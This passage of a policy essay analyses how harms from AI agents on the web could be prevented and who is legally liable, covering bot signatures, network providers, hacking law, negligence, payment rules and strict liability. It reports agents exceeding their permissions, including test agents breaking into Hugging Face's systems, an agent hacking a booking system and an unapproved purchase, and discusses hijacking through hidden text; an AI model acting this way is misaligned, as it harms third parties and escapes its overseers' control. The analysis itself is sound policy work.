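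Agents also burden platforms with traffic. Platforms have told the researchers that an agent answering one question may generate 20 times as much traffic as a person would. But in 2025 more traffic came from scrapers, programs that copy pages in bulk to train AI models. On sites protected by the network company Cloudflare, scrapers at their peak produced as much as 32 times the traffic of agents working for users. Blocking users' agents would therefore have done little to cut a small site's costs that year. Those figures predate Muse and Dots, so the balance may have changed since.

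Pattison and colleagues would let some communities, such as support groups, keep agents out, but only as an exception that needs a concrete justification. That seems too strict for a volunteer-run site. A hobby forum that bans agents isn't protecting a rival product, and documenting the harm would add work for volunteers who are already short of time. The duty to justify a ban makes more sense for a company the size of Amazon, whose customers would lose much more from a ban.

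Some platforms are small sites with few people to run them, which also limits how much prevention can be expected of platforms in general. The German programmers' wiki that OpenAI's agents took over had hardly anyone left to set a rate limit or ban an account. Sites like this can use free tools such as Cloudflare's Turnstile, which tries to block automated visitors. But Pattison and colleagues note that people soon find ways around them. Someone still has to install the tool, and the volunteers then depend on Cloudflare to judge which visitors are human.

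## The case for network infrastructure providers

A volunteer who installs Cloudflare's Turnstile on a hobby forum hands part of the forum's security to a company that also guards millions of other sites. The argument for giving network infrastructure providers much of the preventive duty is that this kind of arrangement should go further. It has three premises:

1. A few firms carry, host or shield much of the internet.
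2. They see patterns that no single site can see.
3. One change by such a firm can protect millions of sites.

If these premises are true, network firms could be the least-cost avoiders for all the sites that are too small to defend themselves.

### What network firms can see and change

The first premise is true of some parts of the network. W3Techs, which surveys the technology behind websites, has estimated that about a fifth of all websites use Cloudflare. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together receive well over half of customer spending on cloud infrastructure. Internet access is much less concentrated, with thousands of providers worldwide.

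The second premise is most convincing when an attacker spreads a crime across many targets. Suppose a fraudster's agent tries 10,000 stolen card numbers at 10,000 shops, one at each. Each shop sees one unremarkable declined card, but a content delivery network that serves half the shops sees 5,000 failed checkouts by visitors that behave alike. A network provider may have had a similar opportunity to spot the attacks on South Korean banks, since CrowdStrike traced the ones it studied to one internet address, and each bank could see only the visits to its own systems.

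On the third premise, FutureCIO (2026) reports that Cloudflare announced new default settings for customers who join after September 15, with separate settings for AI search, agents and the collection of training data. Many site owners never change a default, so one decision at Cloudflare can determine how a large number of shops treat agents.

How much money this saves depends on the kind of check. In the earlier example, 100 shops each paid $5,000 for a check, and together they prevented $15,000 in losses. If a network firm could run the same check for all of them for $10,000, the shops would together gain $5,000 instead of losing $485,000. This could work for spotting suspicious traffic, but not for comparing a delivery address with a customer's past orders, because each shop keeps those records itself.

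### Why agents are hard to recognise

Before a network firm can apply a shop's rules on agents, it has to know which visitors are agents and whose they are. Even large sites find this hard. In *Web Bot Authentication Use Cases*, Needham and Craig (2025) reported that about 23% of requests to the BBC's website came from bots, even though the site has a robots.txt file, which tells bots where they are unwelcome. They added that the scale was hard to assess because bots were identified so inaccurately.

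To identify agents, sites mostly rely on the user-agent string and the internet address a request comes from. The user-agent string is the label that Perplexity declined to make distinctive, and anyone can copy another program's label. Agents in the cloud often share addresses with unrelated customers, and *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* (Nottingham, 2026) points out that blocking an address also blocks everyone else who uses it, now and possibly long afterwards. People blocked by mistake don't learn why or what they can do about it.

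### A signed request, step by step

Web Bot Auth, which Cloudflare proposed in 2025, would replace these clues with digital signatures. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the current version. If the dishwasher owner's agent used it, a visit to the parts shop would go like this:

1. The deployer creates a secret key and a matching public key, and publishes the public key at a fixed address on its own website.
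2. The agent asks the shop for the pump's page. The deployer's software signs the request with the secret key. It also attaches the address of the public key, the time when the signature expires, and a list of what the signature covers.
3. The request reaches the content delivery network in front of the shop. The network fetches the public key, or uses a stored copy, and checks the signature.
4. The signature turns out to be valid or invalid, or the network can't tell, perhaps because the deployer's website is down.
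5. The network applies the shop's rule. For example, the shop might let this deployer's agents open 60 pages a minute and send visitors it can't verify through its usual bot checks.

A large shop could do the checking itself, but a small one would probably leave it to the network.

The minimum signature covers only the shop's domain name and the address of the public key. Anyone who got hold of one signed request could reuse its signature at the same shop, for any page or order, until it expired. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures last no more than 24 hours. A deployer can also have the signature cover the page's address and a digital fingerprint of the request's contents. An order for the pump would need the fingerprint to protect the delivery address, which is in the contents.

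Stolen keys are another weakness. The deployer can remove the public key from its website, but the thief's signatures will keep working on any network that still stores a copy.

### What a signature proves

A valid signature proves only that someone with a key published at a certain web address signed the request. Meunier and Major write that it "says nothing about who operates the Agent", whether the agent is harmless, or whether anyone authorised the request. The shop can reasonably conclude that Meta is behind the agent if the address is on a domain it knows to be Meta's, but it learns very little if someone registered the domain yesterday.

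Even a signature from a well-known deployer doesn't show that the agent is doing what its principal wants. As with Visa's protocol, a hijacked agent's requests carry a valid signature, so the network would let through an order that sends the woman's pump to a thief, as well as an order for a second pump that the agent placed by mistake.

Some companies promise more than this. Browserbase, which runs browsers in the cloud for other companies' agents, announced that Web Bot Auth would let it "assert the good intentions of our customer's agents". A signature can show that a request came from Browserbase, but it can't show the agent's intentions. If Browserbase checked its customers' intentions in some other way and signed only for those it trusted, a shop would be relying on that check.

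A signature is more useful when many agents cause harm together. If 10,000 agents bring down the parts shop's website and 4,000 of them carry one deployer's signature, the shop can slow those 4,000 and ask the deployer to fix the problem.

### Where the standard stands

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, approved a working group on Web Bot Auth on October 23, 2025, according to the history on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth* page. The group missed its target of sending its main standards for approval by the end of April 2026. The first version of Meunier and Major's draft to carry the working group's name was dated September 1, and the group had not yet sent it for approval. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google, and both companies have a commercial interest in the result.

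The IETF charter covers agents that visit websites for a user, but the group won't develop ways to verify the user behind an agent, track agents' reputations, or spot bots that don't use its standard. The charter also leaves out interfaces meant only for machines, which probably excludes the structured checkouts that Muse can use with Shopify and Stripe. A finished standard would help a shop recognise an agent it has dealt with before, but the shop would still have to decide whether to trust it.

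### Traffic lights for agents

Signatures are one part of a larger plan. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares training a model to giving someone driving lessons. Safe roads also need traffic lights, speed cameras and emergency lanes, and agents will need similar systems outside the model. The paper proposes three functions for these systems.

The first is attributing actions to particular agents and people. A licence plate does this for cars, since the police can use it to look up the driver but most people can't. An agent could similarly be linked to a legal identity that a trusted intermediary reveals only to someone with a good reason to ask. Each running copy of an agent could also have its own ID. If Meta signed for every copy of Muse with one key, a shop dealing with a hijacked copy would have to block all of them or none. Individual IDs would let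 it block only the hijacked copy. Certificates could add claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use or how closely a person supervises it.

Certificates are only as reliable as the organisation that issues them. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often did no checking. One study found that sites with its seal were less trustworthy than sites without it.

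The second function is shaping how agents interact with others. Agents could reach a service through a separate channel from the one people use. If ten thousand agents swamped the parts shop, the shop could slow that channel while human customers kept buying pumps. It could also close the channel if malicious text began spreading between agents. This only works if agents use the channel, so the shop might offer them a faster connection or simpler pages. As agents get better at using ordinary web pages, they have less reason to switch.

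The third function is detecting and remedying harm. Shops and other agents could report incidents to a shared system. This would be especially useful for agents that people run on their own computers, since no company monitors them. Rollbacks would undo an agent's actions where possible, as banks already do with fraudulent payments. Chan and colleagues warn that easy rollbacks could make developers and users less careful, because others would have to undo their mistakes.

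This is a good case for shared infrastructure but a weaker one for making network firms responsible for it. A content delivery network could run a separate channel for agents, but it can't bring back a pump that has already shipped. Chan and colleagues expect online platforms to be crucial in getting people to link agents to legal identities, and much of the rest depends on developers and deployers.

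### An authority layer

A shop still can't tell from any of this what the woman allowed her agent to do. Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026) argue in *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency* that the internet needs a way for a site to find out which agent is acting, for whom, and what that person authorised, for how long and under what conditions. They also argue that the person should be able to withdraw the permission.

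Komaitis and Chowdhury think several technical projects are already building what they call "an authority layer for the Internet". One project lets agents connect to outside tools, another lets agents from different companies communicate, and some proposals at the IETF deal with delegation. They worry that these projects will be technically compatible but lack a shared way to determine who is accountable. They want all the projects to adopt "verifiable human delegation" as a common principle.

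In the pump example, this might mean the woman signs a permission similar to the mandates payment companies are developing. Each company that handles the request would pass the permission along, and the shop would check the order against it. Unlike a mandate, the permission would also cover email, code and anything else an agent does. Neither would do much against a fake shop, which has no reason to check orders.

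The main difficulty is keeping track of the permission as it passes through several companies. Meunier and Major allow an agent and a remote browser to sign the same request, but the second signature shows only that the browser forwarded it, not that the agent had authorised the browser. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (2025) reports that participants at a workshop in Washington called the wider problem a "traceability crisis". They suggested attaching records that stay with an agent as it moves between systems. Tang and Saadé (2026), in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, also recommend making authorisation revocable, so that an agent can lose its permissions if it starts behaving suspiciously.

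Komaitis and Chowdhury admit that the technical standards are the easier part. If powerful companies negotiate how to divide responsibility, the records may show exactly which agent acted while the user still has nobody to complain to.

### Checking who rents the computers

Network firms have had to deal with criminals before, and one approach is for cloud hosts to check who their customers are, as banks must. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would require American cloud hosts and their foreign resellers to verify the identities of foreign customers and keep records about them. The proposal followed a 2021 presidential order responding to foreign hackers who rent American servers and move on before investigators can trace them.

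Such checks would help most against misuse. If a criminal rents computers to run an open-weight model, the host may be the only company that deals with him.

The checks have gaps. A criminal can use a stolen identity, rent from a careless host in another country, or take over someone else's computers, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. Chan and colleagues point out that checks on cloud companies miss people who run agents on their own machines. A host can also know who rents a server without knowing what an agent on it is doing. The best argument for customer checks is that they make it easier to find the culprit later, which might deter some criminals.

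### What happened when networks cut off botnets

The other approach is to disconnect the attacker. In November 2008, two internet providers cut off McColo, a Californian hosting firm, after a journalist showed them evidence that criminals were using it to control botnets. Worldwide spam fell by about two-thirds almost overnight, but it was roughly back to its old level by the following spring because the spammers had moved elsewhere.

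The Conficker worm, which infected millions of computers from late 2008, was harder to cut off. Every day, infected machines calculated a list of domain names and checked them for new instructions. Security companies and the organisations that manage domain names calculated the same lists and registered or blocked the names first. Conficker's creators then released a version that generated 50,000 names a day across more than 100 national domains, so the defenders had to get organisations around the world to cooperate. They largely stopped its creators from sending new instructions that way, but many of the computers stayed infected for years.

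These cases show that network firms can act against botnets on a scale no individual victim could match, but that an attacker who still has money and skill often comes back. A swarm of AI agents might be harder to disconnect than Conficker. For example, the OpenAI agents that left messages on a German wiki were using a legitimate website, which a network can't cut off without also harming its honest users. But a swarm needs computing power, which gives cloud hosts a better chance of noticing it.

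### The end-to-end argument

People have long objected to putting more intelligence into the network. In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984), the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer, David Reed and David Clark considered how to move a file safely from one computer to another. A network could check every piece for errors on the way. But the file might also be damaged when the first computer reads it from its disk or when the second one saves it, so the receiving computer has to check the complete file anyway. They concluded that the network can't fully provide a function that depends on knowledge only the computers at each end have.

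In a hijacking, for example, whether an order is wrong depends on what the woman asked for and what the shop knows about her. A check in the network can't replace checks by the deployer and the shop, and it may cause harm if they rely on it instead of doing their own.

But Saltzer, Reed and Clark also accepted that a partial check inside the network can be worthwhile if it improves performance. Network firms have a stronger reply in the case of overload. If unwanted traffic fills the parts shop's internet connection, customers' requests can't get through even if the shop filters traffic at its own end, so someone has to remove the unwanted traffic before it reaches that connection.

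Encryption strengthens the objection because it hides what an agent does on a site from the internet access provider. The provider can still notice a sudden flood of requests or a machine that contacts thousands of sites an hour. A content delivery network decrypts the traffic, so it can see what the agent does, but it can also see customers' passwords and addresses. Asking network firms to look for bad orders would give them more reasons to examine this information.

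### Agents that do not sign

Criminals won't sign their agents' requests with keys that can be traced to them. Meunier and Major acknowledge that their protocol is for honest agents that identify themselves to sites. They also warn that a missing signature isn't evidence of anything, since most requests, including those from people, are unsigned.

Signatures can still help by making unsigned traffic easier to judge. Suppose a shop has 1,000 visitors that look automated, of which 900 are customers' agents and 100 are fraudsters. If it blocks them all, it loses nine customers for every fraudster it stops. If 800 of the customers' agents sign and the shop lets those in, it loses only one customer per fraudster by blocking the rest.

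This works only if fraudsters can't sign too, but under Web Bot Auth they can, because anyone can set up a website and publish a key. The shop therefore has to accept only signatures it recognises, rather than all valid ones, which puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage.

Cloudflare proposes paying more attention to how visitors behave. Lee and Elmore, in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, describe a person who browses a shop and then hands the checkout to an agent, which makes the visit partly human and partly automated. They think a site should ask whether the behaviour is abusive. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) adds the case of a visually impaired person whose screen reader doesn't produce the usual human patterns. Judging behaviour should help against card testing and floods of requests, but it does much less against a single hijacked order,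 which can look exactly like a legitimate one.

### Losing anonymity

If every agent has to identify itself, people will find it harder to use the web anonymously. Chan and colleagues warn that this could discourage whistleblowers and endanger people whose enemies are looking for them. Attackers could also use a log of an agent's activity to learn which sites it visits often and hide malicious instructions there.

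How much anonymity a user loses depends on who signs the agent's requests. Meunier and Major advise against tying a key to an individual. A Muse user whose requests carried only Meta's signature would be one of millions. But someone who runs an open-source agent under her own domain name might identify herself with every request, even though she may have chosen to run her own agent to protect her privacy.

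*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a way around this. An agent's operator registers with an organisation called an anchor, which checks that the operator meets certain conditions, such as being a registered company or having paid a deposit. When the agent visits a site, it uses cryptography to prove that an operator vetted by that anchor is behind the request, without revealing which one. The site can still limit how many requests each agent makes, because the agent's credential allows only a certain number.

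In return, the site gives up the ability to block one misbehaving operator by name or to review what that operator's agents have done over time. If the anchor's conditions are easy to meet, an attacker can register repeatedly. Rescorla and Barnes note that the design has had little security analysis.

sysdesign-wiki's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026), a summary of Cloudflare's post, describes the underlying problem as a trilemma in which a system can be decentralised, anonymous or accountable, but only two of these at once. Web Bot Auth roughly gives up anonymity. Anonymous credentials keep it but make everyone depend on the anchors. A large content delivery network could run its own anchor, in which case agents would be anonymous to the shops but would still need the network's approval.

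### The power of gatekeepers

Whoever decides which signatures shops recognise will have a lot of power over who can offer an agent. Cloudflare already keeps a list of signed agents, which owners apply to join through a form in its dashboard (Cloudflare, *The age of agents*). Nemethi (2025), in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, published by Agent Community, supports signed requests in principle but objects that this design "centers Cloudflare as the arbiter and on-ramp". Nemethi accepts that manual vetting and minimum traffic levels make the list more reliable. But a new agent has no traffic and will struggle to get any without access to websites.

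Cloudflare has proposed a common format for lists of agents' keys, which anyone could write and any site could use. It hopes this will support "an open ecosystem of curators". Under its charter, the IETF working group will try "to avoid architectural bottlenecks". Nottingham describes a broader disagreement among participants. Some fear that sites will start demanding authentication from every bot, which would favour companies that are already large. Others think sites deserve more control after what they see as "an onslaught of bot traffic". Nottingham adds that some bots also have great power over websites, so weakening bots doesn't always help the powerful.

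The open format would be an improvement, but it won't do much if most sites use their network firm's default list, and small business owners are unlikely to compare curators. A firm whose default list covers a large share of the web should therefore publish its criteria, give reasons when it rejects an agent, and let an independent party hear appeals. Blocking by internet address currently offers none of these safeguards, so a list that included them could be fairer.

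Concentration also makes mistakes more damaging. On November 18, 2025, a file used by Cloudflare's bot-detection system grew beyond its size limit and crashed software throughout the company's network. Many sites, including ChatGPT and X, were unavailable for hours. Chan and colleagues cite a 2008 case in which a Pakistani internet provider tried to block YouTube within Pakistan and accidentally took it down worldwide, because the system that directs internet traffic did not check whether networks really had the routes they announced. Networks have been slow to adopt a more secure version of that system, partly because each gains little until many others have switched. Agent infrastructure with a similar flaw could be just as hard to replace once millions of sites depended on it.

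## Who is liable in law after an agent does harm

A company that could have taken a precaution at the lowest cost, but didn't, can still owe the victim nothing. That depends on liability law, which the US government is now relying on heavily. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue existing liability law will do more for AI safety than new rules would. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security told her it "remains unsettled" whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share the responsibility.

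No single rule covers harm done by agents. An agent is property in law and can't be sued or prosecuted, so a victim has to connect the harm to a person or a company. Criminal liability depends mostly on what that person or company intended. Civil liability can depend on other things, such as whether a company was careful or what it promised, so a company whose agent breaks into a system may have to pay damages even if it committed no crime.

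### Hacking laws and intent

The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. Britain's Computer Misuse Act requires that a person intend to get access and know that the access is unauthorised. Some of the agents that broke into Hugging Face wrote that they were out of bounds, but software has no intent in law, and nobody at OpenAI told them to do it. A prosecutor also cannot simply attribute intent to the company. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* quotes the rule that corporate criminal liability "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees".

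Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published accounts of the incident would make them read like an indictment that included a confession.

Most of the lawyers whom reporters interviewed in 2026 doubted that a prosecution would succeed. According to Johnson (2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*), Leonard Bailey, who used to run the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, would not pursue a CFAA charge under the current statute. Department policy requires prosecutors to prove that a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Kiran Raj, another former official, said it would be "pretty hard" to attribute an agent's intentions to the company (Tucker, 2026, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*).

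Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, also thought a criminal case unlikely to succeed. In eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026), he said a company would have to be at least reckless, meaning "substantially certain the crime would occur". Criminal lawyers usually define recklessness less strictly, as consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and OpenAI's conduct comes closer to that.

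Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) make the best opposing case in *AI Gone Rogue*, arguing that the CFAA's provision on recklessly causing damage could apply to a company that tests a capable hacking model with its safeguards off and a possible route to the internet. They cite the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread through university and military computers in 1988 without further direction from him, and a civil case against Porsche over a remote software update that unintentionally damaged a car.

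However, the provision applies to someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and recklessly causes damage as a result, so recklessness about the access itself is not enough. Morris intended his program to enter other people's computers, and Porsche intended to send its update, but OpenAI wanted its agents to stay where they were.

The next company may have a weaker defence. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first company could say it didn't know its agents could do such a thing. Later companies will know that agents sometimes break out, but the prosecutor needs to prove that the company knew its agent was breaking into the specific company that was harmed.

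Prosecution is easier when a person intended the harm. Whoever attacked the South Korean banks is a hacker, whatever tools he used. The case against the fraudster who hides text on the repair forum is less clear, because he only posted on a site that was open to him. Cornell Policy Review's *Ignore Prior Instructions* argues that cybercrime law fails to cover indirect prompt injection, while an article in Lawfare argues that manipulating an AI system can be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Either way, he may be guilty of ordinary fraud, but prosecutors would have to find him first.

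### Negligence

A civil claim requires less proof than a prosecution and usually doesn't depend on intent. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said his company would not sue for now, so the obvious test case may never reach a court. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026).

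To win a negligence claim, a claimant has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and was careless, and that the carelessness caused a loss of a kind the law compensates. To show carelessness, Hugging Face could point out that OpenAI didn't stop its test in response to the June alert.

The hardest element is carelessness, because there is little agreement yet on what a careful AI company does. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told eNCA that the law here is "all a bit unwritten". Defendants can also argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do, but Calo expects that argument to weaken quickly now that such incidents have begun.

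Claimants may be able to prove fault without explaining what happened inside the model. Anat Lior of Drexel University told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that alone. The inference is weaker when an attacker hijacks an agent to make a purchase, because some attacks will succeed even against a careful deployer. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Donald Hawthorne, a lawyer at Carter Ledyard, questions whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk. Under Learned Hand's rule, a deployer that has taken every worthwhile precaution isn't negligent, so victims bear the remaining losses.

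American courts also often reject negligence claims between strangers for purely financial losses. If ten thousand agents bring down the parts shop's website, the shop loses a morning's sales but suffers no property damage, so it may have no claim even against a careless deployer.

### Product liability

A product liability claim concerns the condition of the product, so the victim may not have to prove that the maker was careless. In the United States, the usual grounds are a dangerous design or a missing warning. A victim who alleges a dangerous design often has to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. CaMeL, the design that keeps hostile text from changing an agent's plan, might qualify, although a deployer would reply that it makes agents complete fewer tasks.

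It isn't clear that an agent is a product. Mukherjee and Chang point out that an influential summary of American law ties product liability to tangible property. But courts have started to be more flexible. According to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, a judge allowed a product liability claim against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed.

The European Union has settled this point by legislation. From December 9, 2026, member states must apply a new product liability directive that treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that companies put on the market after that date. The claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but gets several kinds of help:

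- A court can order the company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect that the claimant has shown to be likely.
- A company can be liable for a defect that it could have fixed with an update.
- A company can't reduce what it owes an injured person by pointing out that a hacker also contributed to the damage.

The last rule fits hijacking well. But the directive compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury, damage to private property, and the loss or corruption of data that they don't use for work. If a hijacked agent wipes someone's family photographs, the directive could cover the cost of recovering them. It doesn't cover a stolen €70, which is a purely financial loss, or Hugging Face's costs, because Hugging Face is a company. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside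 any commercial activity, so it doesn't cover a volunteer's harness.

### Contract terms

Someone who sues for breach of contract needs a binding agreement, a broken promise and a resulting loss. Most outsiders harmed by an agent have no such agreement, so they cannot sue on this basis. Hugging Face had no agreement with OpenAI about OpenAI's tests, and the shop in the overload example has none with the agents' deployers.

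The dishwasher owner does have a contract with her agent's deployer, but the deployer wrote it and may have limited its own liability. OpenAI's 2024 terms for American consumers, for example, limited its liability to $100 or the amount the customer had paid in the past year, whichever was greater. She is also bound by what her agent agrees to. Under the law of most American states, programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. If her agent mistakes a slow page for a failed order and buys a second pump, she probably owes the shop for both, unless it accepts returns.

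Contracts can do much more between companies. After Anthropic's disclosure, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler advised businesses to check whether their agreements with model providers and testing firms require the other company to notify them of incidents that start on its systems. Such a clause helps a business find out that it has a claim.

### Answering for the systems a business puts to work

Businesses have tried arguing that an automated system acted on its own. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. But the airline didn't give the reduction after travel, as another page of its website explained, and it refused to pay him.

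Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. The tribunal said the airline had in effect suggested that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this "a remarkable submission". In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether from a fixed page or a chatbot, and ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt about C$812 including fees.

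A German court reached a similar result in June 2026. It held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves, according to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026).

The principle is sound, but *Moffatt* doesn't extend easily to a break-in. Other courts don't have to follow a small-claims tribunal, and the claim was for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care as a customer, that it carelessly misled him, and that he reasonably relied on what he read and lost money. A customer misled about a pump by a shop's sales agent could make a similar claim, but Hugging Face didn't rely on anything OpenAI's agents told it.

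Employer's liability seems to fit better, because an employer has to pay for wrongs that its staff commit in the course of their work, however careful the employer was. But LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* explains that the employee must have committed a legal wrong. An agent can't commit one, because it has no legal duties to breach. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns that agents could do things that would be crimes for a person, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). This is accurate for a company that was careful, but too pessimistic if he also means companies that were negligent, since they could be liable for their own negligence.

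### Who pays for the stolen pump

Few people will sue over $74. The dishwasher owner will instead ask her bank or card company for the money. Payment law is much clearer, as long as everyone agrees on whether she authorised the payment.

In the United States, a credit card holder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use, meaning use by someone who had no authority and from which she got no benefit. The limit for a debit card is also $50 if she reports the problem promptly, but it rises if she waits. In the EU, the payment firm must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The customer bears up to €50, or the full loss if she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. None of these protections applies to a payment the customer authorised.

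Suppose hidden text makes a user's agent buy a $500 gift card for a thief without asking her. Under European law, she didn't consent to the payment, so her bank has to refund her unless it can prove she was grossly negligent. The bank might argue that letting an agent act without asking is grossly negligent, but whether it is remains unsettled.

Under an exception in the American debit card rules, a consumer who gives someone else her card or access code is liable for whatever payments that person makes with it, even beyond what she allowed, until she tells the bank to stop. A company like Meta counts as a person under these rules, though software doesn't, so if she gave her card or code to Meta's agent, the bank could argue that she gave it to Meta. If someone hijacked the agent, she could reply that the hijacker made the payment and she never gave him access.

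In the version of this case from earlier sections, the agent orders from an honest shop but gives the thief's address for delivery, and the user approves the total. Because she consented to pay this shop $74, the payment probably counts as authorised in both the US and Europe. European rules require the approval screen for an online payment to show the amount and the payee, but not the delivery address. Her card company may still treat the order as fraud and take the money back from the shop. If it doesn't, she has to seek compensation from the deployer, whose terms may leave her little to claim.

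If an agent leads its user to a fake shop and nothing arrives, the payment still counts as authorised. But American credit card holders have a separate right to dispute a charge for goods that never came. American law gives debit card users no such right, and neither does EU payment law, though card networks often offer refunds under their own rules. Whether the user can recover the money may therefore depend on which card they gave the agent.

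A user can have even less recourse when an agent exceeds its instructions. In February 2025, Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at The Washington Post, asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for $31 without his approval. He received the eggs, so a card company could argue that he benefited from the purchase.

### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product or activity causes even if it took reasonable care. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Ohm urged Congress to adopt this rule for AI developers. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would apply it to them. The act would make it easier for third parties to sue, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026).

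The proposal for strict liability works best when an agent goes further than its user asked. Axios describes an Australian who asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped somebody else. Under negligence law, the person who lost the spot would have to find out which precautions the developer had skipped, whereas under strict liability they would only have to prove what the agent did. Strict liability also gives developers a legal reason to take risks less often, for example by running fewer hacking tests, because they pay for every accident. Under negligence law, a developer that is careful isn't liable, so it has no such reason.

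Making the developer pay for every theft is less suited to cases where an agent is hijacked, because several parties could have stopped the theft. A marketplace may be able to check addresses more cheaply than the developer, but it would have no reason to do so unless the developer paid it to.

Strict liability for misuse would give developers like Anthropic a strong reason to vet their customers. It would be close to a ban on open-weight models, since their developers would have to pay for crimes they can neither see nor stop. Developers beyond the reach of American courts could ignore it.

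Courts could also impose strict liability without Congress, by extending the rule that already applies to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) argues for something similar. Calo thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they consider AI socially useful. The usual American test also requires that the activity pose a serious risk of physical harm and not be in common use. Shopping agents with millions of users would fail both requirements, while testing hacking models with their safeguards off would at least meet the second.

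### Compulsory insurance

Weil has proposed requiring AI companies to carry insurance, as drivers must, so that victims get paid. Insurers would have their own money at stake, so they could charge less for agents that have spending limits or run on isolated computers, and refuse to cover reckless ones.

Insurers could price overreach most easily, once they had a few years of claims to learn from. Hijacking is harder to insure, because one flaw in a popular model could produce a million claims in the same week. In late 2025, several American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from some business policies, which suggests they weren't confident they could price the risk. Misuse is the hardest to insure, because criminals won't buy cover and liability policies normally exclude harm that the policyholder causes on purpose.

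In Britain, all motor insurers pay into a fund that compensates people hit by uninsured or untraced drivers. A levy on AI companies could similarly compensate people harmed by agents that nobody can identify, though it would not make any particular company more careful.

### Tracing fault along the chain

The third approach divides the loss according to what each party did. Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts use the agent's behaviour as evidence about the people behind it. Courts would treat the agent's pursuit of goals as a stand-in for intent, its predictions as a stand-in for foresight, and its safety features as a measure of the care someone took. They would then map who influenced what and divide the blame among developers, deployers and users.

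A map of responsibility suits the Hugging Face attack, for which there are thousands of pages of transcripts and one company behind nearly every choice. It also suits misuse, because it would identify first the person who gave the agent its criminal purpose and then anyone who carelessly helped. In a hijacking, the forum, the deployer and the shop could each bear a share of the responsibility, which is fairer than holding one of them liable for everything. But nobody will commission such a map over a $74 theft, so for small thefts the payment rules matter much more.

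Some bills before Congress divide responsibility more simply. One, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would amend the CFAA. According to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. Developers would be liable if they failed to install reasonable safeguards and knew or should have known that the agent could hack. This would close the gap that protected OpenAI, but "should have known" is a negligence standard, and the bill attaches criminal penalties to it. The bill also covers only hacking, so it would not apply to a hijacked purchase.

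The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley introduced with Senator Dick Durbin in 2025, would let a deployer ask to be dismissed from a case if the developer is available and able to pay (Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*). This is convenient for victims but a poor rule for agents, because the deployer controls the agent's permissions and spending limits. Another Senate bill would make both companies pay if both contributed to the harm (Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*). Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full damages from whichever company can pay, and the companies then settle their shares between themselves.

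### When the threat of paying changes little

Liability prevents harm only if a company expects to pay. Economists call a firm judgment-proof if it has too little money to pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a start-up's agent has a 1% chance each year of causing $50 million of damage, and a precaution that costs $100,000 a year would halve that chance. The precaution is worthwhile because it prevents an expected $250,000 of damage a year. But if the start-up has only $2 million, that is the most it can lose, so the precaution saves it just $10,000 a year. It won't buy the precaution under negligence or strict liability, however severe the law is.

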